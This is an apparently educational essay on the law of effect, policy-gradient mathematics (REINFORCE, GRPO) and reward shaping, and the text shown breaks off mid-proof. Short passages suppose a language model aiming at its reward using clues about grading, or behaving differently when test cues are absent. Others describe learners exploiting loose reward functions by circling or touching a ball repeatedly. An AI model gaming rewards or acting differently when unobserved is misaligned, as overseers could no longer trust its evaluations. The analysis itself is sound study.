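# Reward shaping and what rewarding a learner predicts about its later behaviour

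## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The law of effect, a principle in the psychology of learning, holds that behaviour followed by a reward tends to recur in similar situations. For example, a dog that is given a biscuit a few times for sitting starts to sit more often. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the principle and gave it its classic wording, based partly on his experiments with animals. It is now the usual way to explain reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. Companies use this method as part of training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, so the question of how a reward affects later behaviour now applies to software as well as animals.

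The owner in the kitchen probably believes three things: that the dog will sit again in the kitchen, that it will also sit in the park or at the vet's, and that it sits to get biscuits. These are predictions about recurrence, spread and motive, and one can be right while another is wrong. A dog might sit on cue in the kitchen for years and ignore the same cue in the park. Another might sit everywhere out of habit, with or without biscuits, so that the prediction about spread is right and the one about motive is wrong. A dog that does sit to get biscuits may stop once it learns to nose open the cupboard where the owner keeps them. This should worry anyone who relies on training, because if the owner is right about the motive in such a case, the trained behaviour would lapse as soon as something else was more rewarding.

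The predictions also need different tests. The owner can test recurrence by counting how often the dog sits in the kitchen, but to test spread, the owner has to see whether it also sits in the park. To test motive, the owner has to change what sitting earns, or give the dog another way to get the biscuit, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Thorndike's wording

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated the law for "several responses made to the same situation". A response that brings the animal satisfaction will, "other things being equal, be more firmly connected with the situation", and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way. More intense satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

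Read strictly, Thorndike's law of effect covers only the strengthening of a connection between one situation and one response. The popular version adds "similar situations". Thorndike did think that responses carry over to other situations, but he explained this with a separate principle, the "law of assimilation or analogy". Under this principle, a situation for which the animal has no settled response may call up whatever response it has already connected with "some situation much like it". The principle doesn't specify how alike the two situations must be.

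The phrase "other things being equal" is also an important part of the claim. Among the things that must be equal, Thorndike included how often and how vigorously the animal had made the response before, how readily that response connects with the situation (he admitted that this was hard to illustrate), and how closely the satisfaction was tied to the response. To illustrate the last, he imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the fourth. Attention matters too, so a cat that happens to push the button with its nose while clawing at a gap will learn less from its escape than one attending mainly to the button.

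Thorndike deliberately left motive out of the law of effect. He rejected the doctrine that an animal's need for a certain behaviour helps to produce it, and wrote that relief from a difficulty acts "only as a premium to the connection" that brought the relief. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains the original theory, the animal does not associate its response with the reinforcer or come to expect anything. Loosely speaking, it just comes to feel like making the response. On this account, a dog that was given a biscuit for sitting sits again because the biscuit strengthened its tendency to sit, not because it is trying to get another. Thorndike may have been wrong about this, but anyone who infers a motive from the law of effect is adding to it.

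### From satisfaction to reinforcement, and the charge of circularity

*The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) recounts that Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who proposed similar principles in the nineteenth century, explained what makes an outcome satisfying by appealing to pleasure and pain. Thorndike wanted a definition that an observer could apply without asking how the animal felt. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal "does nothing to avoid" and often acts to attain or preserve. He added that only observation can establish with any certainty what satisfies a given animal, and that satisfiers need not be good for it. His human examples include overeating and alcoholic intoxication.

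B. F. Skinner, whose experiments on rats and pigeons dominated the next stage of this research, stopped using the idea of satisfaction. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957) he wrote of consequences that are "rewarding or, more technically, reinforcing", which raise the probability of further responding. "Reinforcing" describes an outcome's effect on how often a behaviour occurs, while "satisfying" had described the animal's attitude to the outcome. In psychology, a reward is the thing the learner receives, such as a biscuit, and reinforcement is the increase in behaviour that it causes. One can occur without the other. For example, giving a biscuit to a dog that has just finished a meal may not increase any behaviour.

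One objection to Skinner's usage is that it predicts nothing. If a reinforcer is whatever increases the behaviour it follows, then the statement that reinforcers increase behaviour is true by definition. Postman had already seen this problem in Thorndike's definition, which a critic could reword as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought this rewording was probably unfair, but he took the problem seriously. Experimenters can usually discover whether an outcome satisfies an animal only by running a learning experiment, and the satisfaction is supposed to explain the result of that same experiment.

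Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, replied with a story about a Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction. The Martian is watching a rat in a T-maze, a corridor that forks left and right. At first the rat turns each way about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian notes six things that follow only a right turn: the rat ends up nearer a green wall, has twisted its body to the right, is in a knotty-wood box, is closer to the North Pole, is closer to a dynamo across the campus, and is in front of a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one after another and finds that only the seeds make a difference, which is very large provided the rat has gone without food for a while (23 hours in Meehl's example).

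At this stage the Martian has a law about one response in one place. It then finds that the seeds also strengthen pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles. Meehl calls a reinforcer of this kind trans-situational, and he calls the generalisation that all reinforcers are trans-situational the Weak Law of Effect. An experimenter could refute this law by finding an outcome that strengthens one response but cannot strengthen a second, which independent evidence shows the animal is able to learn. The definition only settles what to call a reinforcer, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a reinforcer discovered in the maze also works on the lever. It nearly always does, so a single test of a new outcome supports many predictions.

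Meehl allowed exceptions. For example, he doubted that anyone could use food to train a hungry cat to take some liver to a box on the other side of a room and drop it in, since the cat would eat the liver. He also distinguished the Weak Law from a Strong Law, under which every learned increase in a response requires a reinforcer, and called the step from the Weak Law to the Strong Law a "rash inductive leap".

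The reply seems to answer the charge of circularity, but the word "trans-situational" can mislead. In Meehl's story, the seeds' power to reinforce carries over to new situations, but the learned behaviour does not. The Martian has to reward each new response, and nothing in the Weak Law implies that a rat rewarded for turning right in one maze will turn right anywhere else. In the dog's case, the Weak Law implies that biscuits which taught it to sit will probably also teach it to lie down, but not that the dog will sit in the park.

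### Reinforcement learning and the training of language models

In reinforcement learning the word "reward" changes its meaning. It refers to a number that the training process assigns to what the learner did. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; in current systems the rule is usually a neural network. One attempt from start to finish, such as a game of chess or an answer to a question, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return from the start is

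r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, in the simplest case by making actions that led to high reward more probable.

Often, though, it is unclear which actions led to the reward. A chess program that wins after forty moves may receive one number for all forty, even if some were blunders. Working out which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen is called the problem of credit assignment, and Thorndike's delayed doors and inattentive cat are early examples. The problem affects what it means to say that someone rewarded a behaviour. When the dog got its biscuit it was sitting, but it was also on the blue mat, looking up at its owner and wagging its tail. The owner meant to reward only the sitting, but the biscuit followed all of these.

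Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge and varied body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to maximise the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens that come next in the text. This stage uses no rewards and produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model, which has learned a lot about the world but does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train this model to reproduce example responses to example instructions, again without rewards.

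The model then writes its own responses, which the training process scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as "rewarding" desirable outputs and "penalising" undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they come from a check on correctness, which suits mathematics and programming. The terms from the previous paragraphs apply fairly well here. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, each token is an action, and the whole response is an episode, often with a single reward at the end.

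In supervised fine-tuning somebody else supplies the behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a behaviour before it can be rewarded. The outcome of reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it already has when reinforcement learning begins.

The model also differs from the dog in that it may never encounter its reward. The dog smells, tastes and eats the biscuit, and may remember it. Training software computes a number after the model has finished its response and uses that number to change the weights, but the number need never appear in any text the model reads. Meehl's laws about food all include a condition on how recently the rat has eaten. A weight update has no such condition, because the software applies it whether or not anything in the model corresponds to wanting. This makes the model a better fit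 than the dog for Thorndike's original picture, in which a connection gets stronger and the learner expects nothing.

The prediction about motive also means something different for a model than for a dog. A dog that sits to get biscuits is after something it has already encountered. A model could aim at its reward only if it had learned about the reward some other way, perhaps from pretraining text about how developers train models or from clues in a task about how the grading works. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such an aim, and the law of effect alone cannot settle the question.

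### What can differ on the later occasion

Thorndike started from the axiom that an animal in the same situation will make the same response unless the animal itself has changed. This helps locate where predictions from reward go wrong, because an unexpected change in response must come from a change in the animal or its situation.

The most obvious source is the situation. The park differs from the kitchen in smells, noise and other dogs, and the owner may badly misjudge which of these matter to the dog. A language model may later face a differently worded prompt, new tools, or a customer with a real problem instead of a training exercise.

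The reward may also be gone. If the owner never brings biscuits to the park, sitting there will tend to fade, a process psychologists call extinction. Developers usually leave a released model's weights fixed while people use it, so the absence of reward cannot weaken a behaviour. But signs that a reward is on offer, such as a visible test, can be part of the situation, and a model that behaved well when they were present may behave differently without them.

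The effect of a reward also depends on the learner's prior, meaning the tendencies it had before the rewards began. The same biscuits will affect a puppy that has never sat on cue differently from a retired gundog that sat to a whistle for ten years. A result from one learner therefore applies to another only to the extent that both started with similar tendencies, which two language models with different pretraining may not have.

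Finally, the learner may have changed or been replaced since it received the reward. Dogs age, fall ill and pick up other habits. Developers continue training a model after they stop using a given reward, replace it with a successor, or train a new model on the old one's outputs (distillation). In the last two cases, the original reward may never have directly changed the weights of the network whose behaviour is being predicted.

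## The mathematics of a single reward

When software uses a reward to change a network's weights, it applies an explicit formula, so anyone can calculate how the reward changes the chance of each action. Nobody has such a formula for what a biscuit does in a dog's brain. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented a particularly simple formula of this kind, called REINFORCE, and many of the methods developers now use on language models build on it. The formula partly supports the law of effect, but under it a rewarded action can also become less likely. It also provides a numerical measure for the vague phrase "similar situations".

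### Deriving the update

Suppose a learner faces one situation and can take action A, B or C. Its network holds one adjustable number for each action, called a logit: θ_A, θ_B and θ_C. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each one and divides by the total:

π(a) = exp(θ_a) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B) + exp(θ_C)]

Equal logits give each action a probability of one third. Raising one action's logit makes that action more likely at the expense of the other two. The expected reward J is the reward for each action, r(a), weighted by the probability of taking it:

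J = Σ π(a) r(a)

Training should change the logits so that J goes up. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how much J changes with each logit, and so gives the direction in which J rises fastest. The rewards themselves don't depend on the logits, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The learner can't compute this sum, because the sum includes the rewards for all three actions and the learner has tried only one. A piece of school calculus gets round the problem. The slope of log x is 1/x, so ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

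∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

Each term is now weighted by π(a), which is how often the learner takes that action. So the learner can estimate the sum by taking one action, receiving its reward and computing r(a) ∇log π(a). A single estimate may be far off, but the average over many tries is correct.

The last step is to subtract a fixed number b, called the baseline, from the reward. This changes the average estimate by b Σ ∇π(a), which is zero: probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever one action gains the others lose. The result is the REINFORCE update:

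Δθ = α (r − b) ∇log π(a)

Here α is the step size and b is the baseline, usually the average reward. The advantage, r − b, is how much better the action did than the baseline. Williams proved that with one step size throughout, the average update is α times the gradient of expected reward, for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action just taken.

In words, ∇log π(a) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action the learner just took. The software moves the logits in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. For a small step, the log-probability of that action changes by about

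α (r − b) ‖∇log π(a)‖²

The squared length at the end of the formula can't be negative, so the change has the same sign as the advantage and is proportional to it. The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier.

### How a rewarded action can become rarer

The gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) for A's logit, −π(B) for B's and −π(C) for C's. Suppose the three actions are equally likely at first, the step size is 1, and the learner takes A and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is then ⅔ for A's logit and −⅓ for each of the others, and the change to the logits depends on the baseline.

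| Baseline | Advantage | Change in A's logit | Change in B's and C's logits | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.667 | −0.333 | 0.576 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.333 | −0.167 | 0.452 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.333 | +0.167 | 0.233 |

In every row the learner did the same thing and received the same reward. With a baseline of 0, A's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.576, as the law of effect would lead one to expect. With a baseline of 1.5, it falls to 0.233. (A step size of 1 is large, so the small-step formula is only roughly right here. It gives a rise of 0.667 in A's log-probability in the top row, where the true rise is 0.547.)

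A baseline of 1.5 is a natural choice if B and C each give a reward of 1.75, because 1.5 is then the average reward. A is the worst action in that case, so a learner that repeated A just because it gave some reward would be making a mistake.

On average, a learner with a baseline of 0 doesn't make that mistake. When it takes A, A's logit rises by 0.667. But it takes B or C twice as often, and each time the reward of 1.75 lowers A's logit by 0.583. The average change is a fall of one sixth per try, the same as with a baseline of 1.5. So the baseline determines what a single reward does, while the average over many tries depends on how A's reward compares with the alternatives. Neither fits the simple picture in which a reward strengthens whatever earned it, although the action with the highest reward does gain over many tries.

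### Rewards relative to other answers

Developers of language models often get their baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the software samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each of them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

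Suppose three of four answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the fourth is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so the software pushes the wrong answer down three times as hard as it pushes each right answer up.

Now suppose the fourth answer is also right. All four earn 1, so the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Although every answer was rewarded, training on that prompt does not change the model. It also leaves the model unchanged when all four answers are wrong.

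For right-or-wrong scoring, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the strength of the whole update equals the group's standard deviation. If k answers out of G are right, that is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

This multiplies a direction that runs from the wrong answers towards the right ones. The multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a unanimous group of G answers with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time but 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous. The share in practice depends on how hard the prompts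 are for the model and how the software scores the answers. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes training a model to judge image quality, reports that 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or about 16%, had identical rewards.

The same reward can also have very different effects when a group contains both right and wrong answers. A right answer has an advantage of 0.38 if seven of the eight answers are right and 2.65 if it is the only right one. So what the model learns from a correct answer depends on its other attempts, and a behaviour that already succeeds every time gains nothing from further reward.

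Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that doing so gives questions unequal weight according to their difficulty, and proposed omitting the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback of omitting it: questions that the model nearly always gets wrong then count for less, although a rare right answer to one of them may be valuable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found a second bias, which comes from dividing each answer's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer is then penalised less per word than a short one. This may be part of the reason why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, grew longer during training. If so, the growth came partly from a detail of the update rather than from anything the developers chose to reward.

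### Behaviour the learner never tries

The update contains the gradient for the action the learner took, but no information about what the other actions would have earned. If the learner never produces the best response to a prompt, no reward can reinforce that response directly. Its probability may still rise, as B's and C's did when A's fell to 0.233, but the rise doesn't depend on how good the response is.

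Rarity is nearly as bad in practice. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many answers a model has to write, on average, before it has at least one success and one failure to compare:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

A model that solves a problem half the time needs an average of 3 attempts to produce both a success and a failure. If it solves the problem a tenth of the time, it needs about 10. At one success in a thousand, it needs about 1,000, and a group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time, which is why the model's prior matters so much.

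Training can also narrow the range of answers a model tries. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that under ordinary GRPO the answers to some prompts soon became nearly identical. It attributes this partly to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set ratio, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit has no effect on tokens that are already likely. The ByteDance system raised the upper limit to 28% and kept sampling until every group contained both right and wrong answers. In its tests on a mathematics competition, adding the extra sampling raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. However, *MR-IQA-2* tried the same sampling method, found that it lengthened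 training by about 40%, and went back to GRPO.

### When only the outcome earns a score

So far an episode has consisted of one action. A language model's answer may run to thousands of tokens, with one score at the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update becomes

Δθ = α (r − b) [∇log π(token 1) + ∇log π(token 2) + …]

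The same advantage multiplies every term. Suppose a model starts on a hopeless method, notices, starts again and gets the right answer. If that answer has a positive advantage, the software strengthens the hopeless start along with the recovery. Unlike Thorndike with his inattentive cat, REINFORCE makes no allowance for accidents. Williams described his version for long episodes as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and said this helped to explain why it learned so slowly.

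This partly corrects itself given enough samples. If the hopeless start doesn't affect the outcome, answers that begin with it will be right as often as other answers, and the pushes for and against it will cancel. In a small sample, they may not. In the group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, suppose that two of the right answers began with the hopeless method and the other two answers didn't. The pushes towards the hopeless start add up to 1.15, and those towards starting directly add up to −1.15. The model becomes more likely to start with the hopeless method, purely because of which four answers it happened to write. Later samples may not undo the change, because the model writes them with the altered policy. Developers can add rewards for good intermediate steps, though these cause other problems.

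### Why a reward in one situation changes behaviour in another

A dog trained to sit in the kitchen might also sit in the park. Generalisation like this occurs because the learner uses the same weights in many situations. If it kept a separate set of logits for every situation, a reward in one would have no effect on any other.

The simplest case is a learner that either performs a behaviour or doesn't, and describes each situation s by a list of numbers called features, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. Its logit is a weighted sum of the features:

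z(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The probability of the behaviour is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a logit of 0 means 50%. For this learner, REINFORCE changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = α (r − b)(y − p) φᵢ(s)

where y is 1 if the learner performed the behaviour and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability it had given to performing it. To find the effect in a different situation s′, multiply each change by the corresponding feature of s′ and add up:

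Δz(s′) = α (r − b)(y − p) [φ₁(s)φ₁(s′) + φ₂(s)φ₂(s′) + …]

Only the part in square brackets, the inner product of the two lists of features, depends on s′. Dividing it by the inner product of s's list with itself gives the overlap, which is the fraction of the change in s that carries over to s′. The overlap is 1 for two situations that the learner describes identically and 0 for two that it treats as unrelated, and it can be negative.

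Suppose two robot dogs learn by this rule. Each describes its surroundings with ten yes-or-no features, recorded as 1 or −1, but their sensors differ. The first robot's descriptions of the kitchen and the park agree on nine features and differ on one, so their overlap is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The second robot's descriptions agree on four and differ on six, so their overlap is −0.2. An engineer trains both robots in the kitchen until the logit for sitting on command rises from 0 to 1, which raises the probability of sitting there from 0.5 to 0.73. In the park, where both also started at 0.5, the first robot now sits with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.45. Although the rewards and both places were the same for the two robots, the training made the second slightly less obedient in the park than before.

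"Similar situations" must therefore mean situations that this learner represents as similar. The engineer's opinion of how much a kitchen and a park have in common does not affect the result. Even how the robots record the features matters. If they recorded "no" as 0 instead of −1, no overlap could be negative, so a successful lesson in the kitchen could never make sitting less likely in the park.

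An engineer who knows the features can calculate the overlap between two situations before taking the robot to the park, so the prediction that behaviour will spread between them can fail. This avoids the circularity that would return to the law of effect if we called two situations similar whenever behaviour spread between them. Meehl's reply to the older charge of circularity also applies here.

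The overlap gives only the change in the logit, and the resulting change in probability also depends on the learner's prior. If the first robot's logit for sitting in the park had started at −3, perhaps because of earlier training, the same lesson would have raised its chance of sitting there from about 5% to about 10%. An observer who counted sits in the park might easily conclude that nothing had carried over.

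### From linear learners to deep networks

Language models don't work with a fixed list of features. They compute their own from the text, using the same weights that training adjusts. Part of the account survives anyway. For a small enough step, the logit of any smooth network in s′ changes by approximately

Δz(s′) ≈ α (r − b)(y − p) [∇z(s) · ∇z(s′)]

where ∇z lists how sensitive the logit is to each of the network's weights. The inner product in brackets is the neural tangent kernel. In the linear case the sensitivities are just the features, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. So in a deep network, too, a reward spreads to the situations in which the behaviour depends on the same weights in the same way.

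The overlap doesn't stay fixed in a network of realistic size. In the mathematical limit of infinitely wide networks, under suitable conditions, the kernel stays constant during training, and a single table of overlaps would cover the whole run. In a realistic network, the kernel changes as the weights change, so each reward alters how far the next one will spread, and the order of training can matter. Developers also use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the change to each weight, so the plain inner product is not quite the right measure of overlap. A trait such as honesty also has no single logit, because it shows up in thousands of token choices across situations that nobody can list in advance. The kernel explains why the effect of a reward depends on the learner, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a model trained to be honest about code will be honest about money.

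Some direct evidence of the effects of overlap comes from language models. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three small models mathematics problems, sampled eight answers to each, and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers. Although every right answer had a positive advantage, for many problems the right answers gained very little, and for some they became less likely. This was most noticeable in a model with 1.5 billion weights tested on competition problems.

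The penalties on wrong answers were largely responsible. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the right answers gained more, often several times as much. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. In such cases the software penalises text that shares most of its reasoning with the text it rewards. Their analysis, which treats the model's internal representations as freely adjustable, predicts the most damage where the penalised and rewarded passages have similar representations. Reducing the penalty on the tokens responsible countered the effect and improved scores, which supports this explanation. Removing penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3%. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extended the analysis to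 models that use a search tool, and found that wrong answers to which the model had assigned low probability also make the effect worse.

A rewarded answer can become less likely even when its reward is above the baseline, because the software is penalising a similar answer at the same time. The law of effect describes one response and one outcome, so it doesn't account for this unless "other things being equal" is meant to cover it.

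### What the convergence theorems assume

A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a learning method reaches the best possible policy if it runs forever. If these conditions held for real systems, one could predict the result of training from the rewards alone, since the learner would end up doing whatever brought the most reward.

The classic theorems apply to methods that keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often and reduces its step size on a suitable schedule. Williams had no general theorem of this kind for REINFORCE. He pointed out that even a simple learner with two actions, which moves towards the better one on average, has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared this to a random walk between two barriers,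 where a walker who tends to drift right may still hit the left barrier first and stop there.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed how a learner can get stuck on the worse of two actions. In one of their examples, the better action gives a reward of 1, the worse gives 0, and the baseline is −1. Both advantages are positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it takes, which they call committal behaviour. If it starts repeating the worse action, it samples the better one less often and has fewer chances to correct itself. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that makes larger updates after rare actions. In batches of 100 runs at three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the worse action. Their formula for the risk implies that a learner with a step size of 1 and a 27% initial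 chance of choosing the better action has at least a 55% chance of never choosing it.

The standard proofs don't rule this out because they assume either that the learner knows the true gradient or that the noise in its estimates is bounded. Under the natural policy gradient, the noise can grow without limit as the learner comes to choose one action almost every time. Ordinary REINFORCE keeps the noise bounded in this example, and Chung and colleagues proved a more favourable result for it. They also proved that the learner reaches the best policy if it keeps sampling every action with a large enough probability. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that if the baseline is the policy's own expected reward, the best action's probability can't fall to zero, and the learner converges on the best policy at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.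 In practice, though, developers have to estimate that expected reward.

Real training doesn't come close to meeting the conditions on exploration. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 1,000 tokens each, while the ByteDance system sampled 8,192 responses per round. A physical robot can't safely try every action in every situation, since some would destroy it. Developers stop training after a finite number of updates, by which time the model may be sampling a narrower range of answers than when it started. The model's behaviour at that point depends on the baseline, the step size, the prior and which responses happened to be sampled early.

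Even if a theorem's conditions held, it would cover only the situations that occur in training. The expected reward J is an average over those situations, so two policies that behave identically in all of them have the same J, however much they differ elsewhere. If an engineer rewards a robot for sitting and trains it only in kitchens, a policy of sitting only in kitchens and a policy of sitting everywhere would both be optimal.

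## Reward shaping: extra rewards for steps along the way

A reward can strengthen only what the learner does, so a task that rewards only complete success may teach a beginner nothing for a very long time. Suppose a robot must choose one of four directions ten times in a row, and earns a reward only if all ten choices are right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, even one with nine right choices. Engineers call a reward like this sparse. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes two difficulties with sparse rewards. Before the first success, nothing guides the search, because all failed attempts have the same return. After it, the learner still faces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which actions led to the reward.

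The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the engineer adds smaller rewards for progress, such as one for each right choice. A random choice earns that reward a quarter of the time, so the robot can begin learning all ten choices from its first attempt. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) attributes the gain from good shaping to a shorter "reward horizon", which is roughly the number of decisions a learner has to make before it can use its rewards to tell a good path from a bad one.

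### From training dogs to writing reward functions

The idea comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers from a closet. If the trainer rewards only the complete fetch, the dog may never earn a reward. Instead, the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet on the word "slippers", then for going in and approaching the slippers, and then for going in and picking them up. This is Skinner's method of successive approximation, and it depends on the trainer withdrawing the early rewards. Once the dog reliably approaches the slippers, the trainer stops rewarding it for just entering the closet.

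Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) drew on this idea from psychology in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* to get a simulated bicycle to stay upright and reach a goal. But reward shaping in software usually doesn't withdraw the extra reward. The engineer adds an extra reward F to the task's own reward R and trains the learner on R + F throughout, so a step that earns a bonus early in training still earns it after the learner has mastered the task. A dog trained this way would keep getting biscuits for entering the closet, and might well walk in and out repeatedly to collect them.

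Some methods do remove the extra reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that multiplies it by a coefficient that falls steadily to zero before training ends. This works only if enough training remains for the learner to unlearn any bad habits the bonus taught it. It is also cruder than the dog trainer's method, because it fades the bonus on a fixed schedule, regardless of the learner's progress.

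### Rewards that pay for going in circles

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest. They wrote that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In another well-known case, engineers gave a simulated soccer player a bonus for getting the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly without trying to score.

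The arithmetic behind these failures is easy to see in a task with only three states: a start S, a waypoint W and a goal G. From S the learner can step to W. From W it can step back to S or on to G, which is worth 4 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the reward comes on the second step. Now an engineer adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival at W. Finishing is then worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. But a learner that circles between S and W forever collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth

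1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The policy that earns the most reward now never reaches the goal. A learner that finds this policy is correctly maximising the reward the engineer wrote.

Circling is better only if the bonus is above about 0.84, so a smaller bonus would have been safe. But that threshold depends on the discount factor, the length of the loop and the value of the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.09 would be enough to make circling better. In a realistic task, the engineer may not know that a profitable loop exists until the learner finds it.

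Experts make this kind of mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed reinforcement learning practitioners as they designed rewards for a simulated creature that has to eat and drink. Food and water are in different places, the creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the time it spends not hungry. The practitioners typically judged how good each action was in each situation and gave the better ones higher rewards. This often produced reward functions that specified the wrong task, because a learner maximises the sum of its rewards. The bonus at W would look correct by the practitioners' method, since reaching G is worth four times as much as reaching W, but the learner would still get more total reward by circling.

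Booth and colleagues also found that practitioners could fit a reward function too closely to one learning algorithm. A reward function that worked well after trial and error could work badly with a different algorithm, or with the same algorithm with different settings.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't make circling pay. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

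F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Moving to a more promising state generally earns something, and moving back costs something. Suppose the potential is 1 at W and 0 at S and G. The step from S to W earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Every step out of W costs 1, so going back to S earns −1 and going on to G earns 4 − 1 = 3. Finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6. Each lap of the circle earns 0.9 and then loses 1 a step later, when it counts for 0.9, so circling is worth nothing.

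| Policy | No shaping | Bonus of 1 at W | Potential of 1 at W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to G | 3.60 | 4.60 | 3.60 |
| Circle once, then go to G | 2.92 | 4.73 | 2.92 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The first and last columns are identical, and the proof that this always happens takes only a few lines. Call the states that the learner visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Over the first three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

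[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

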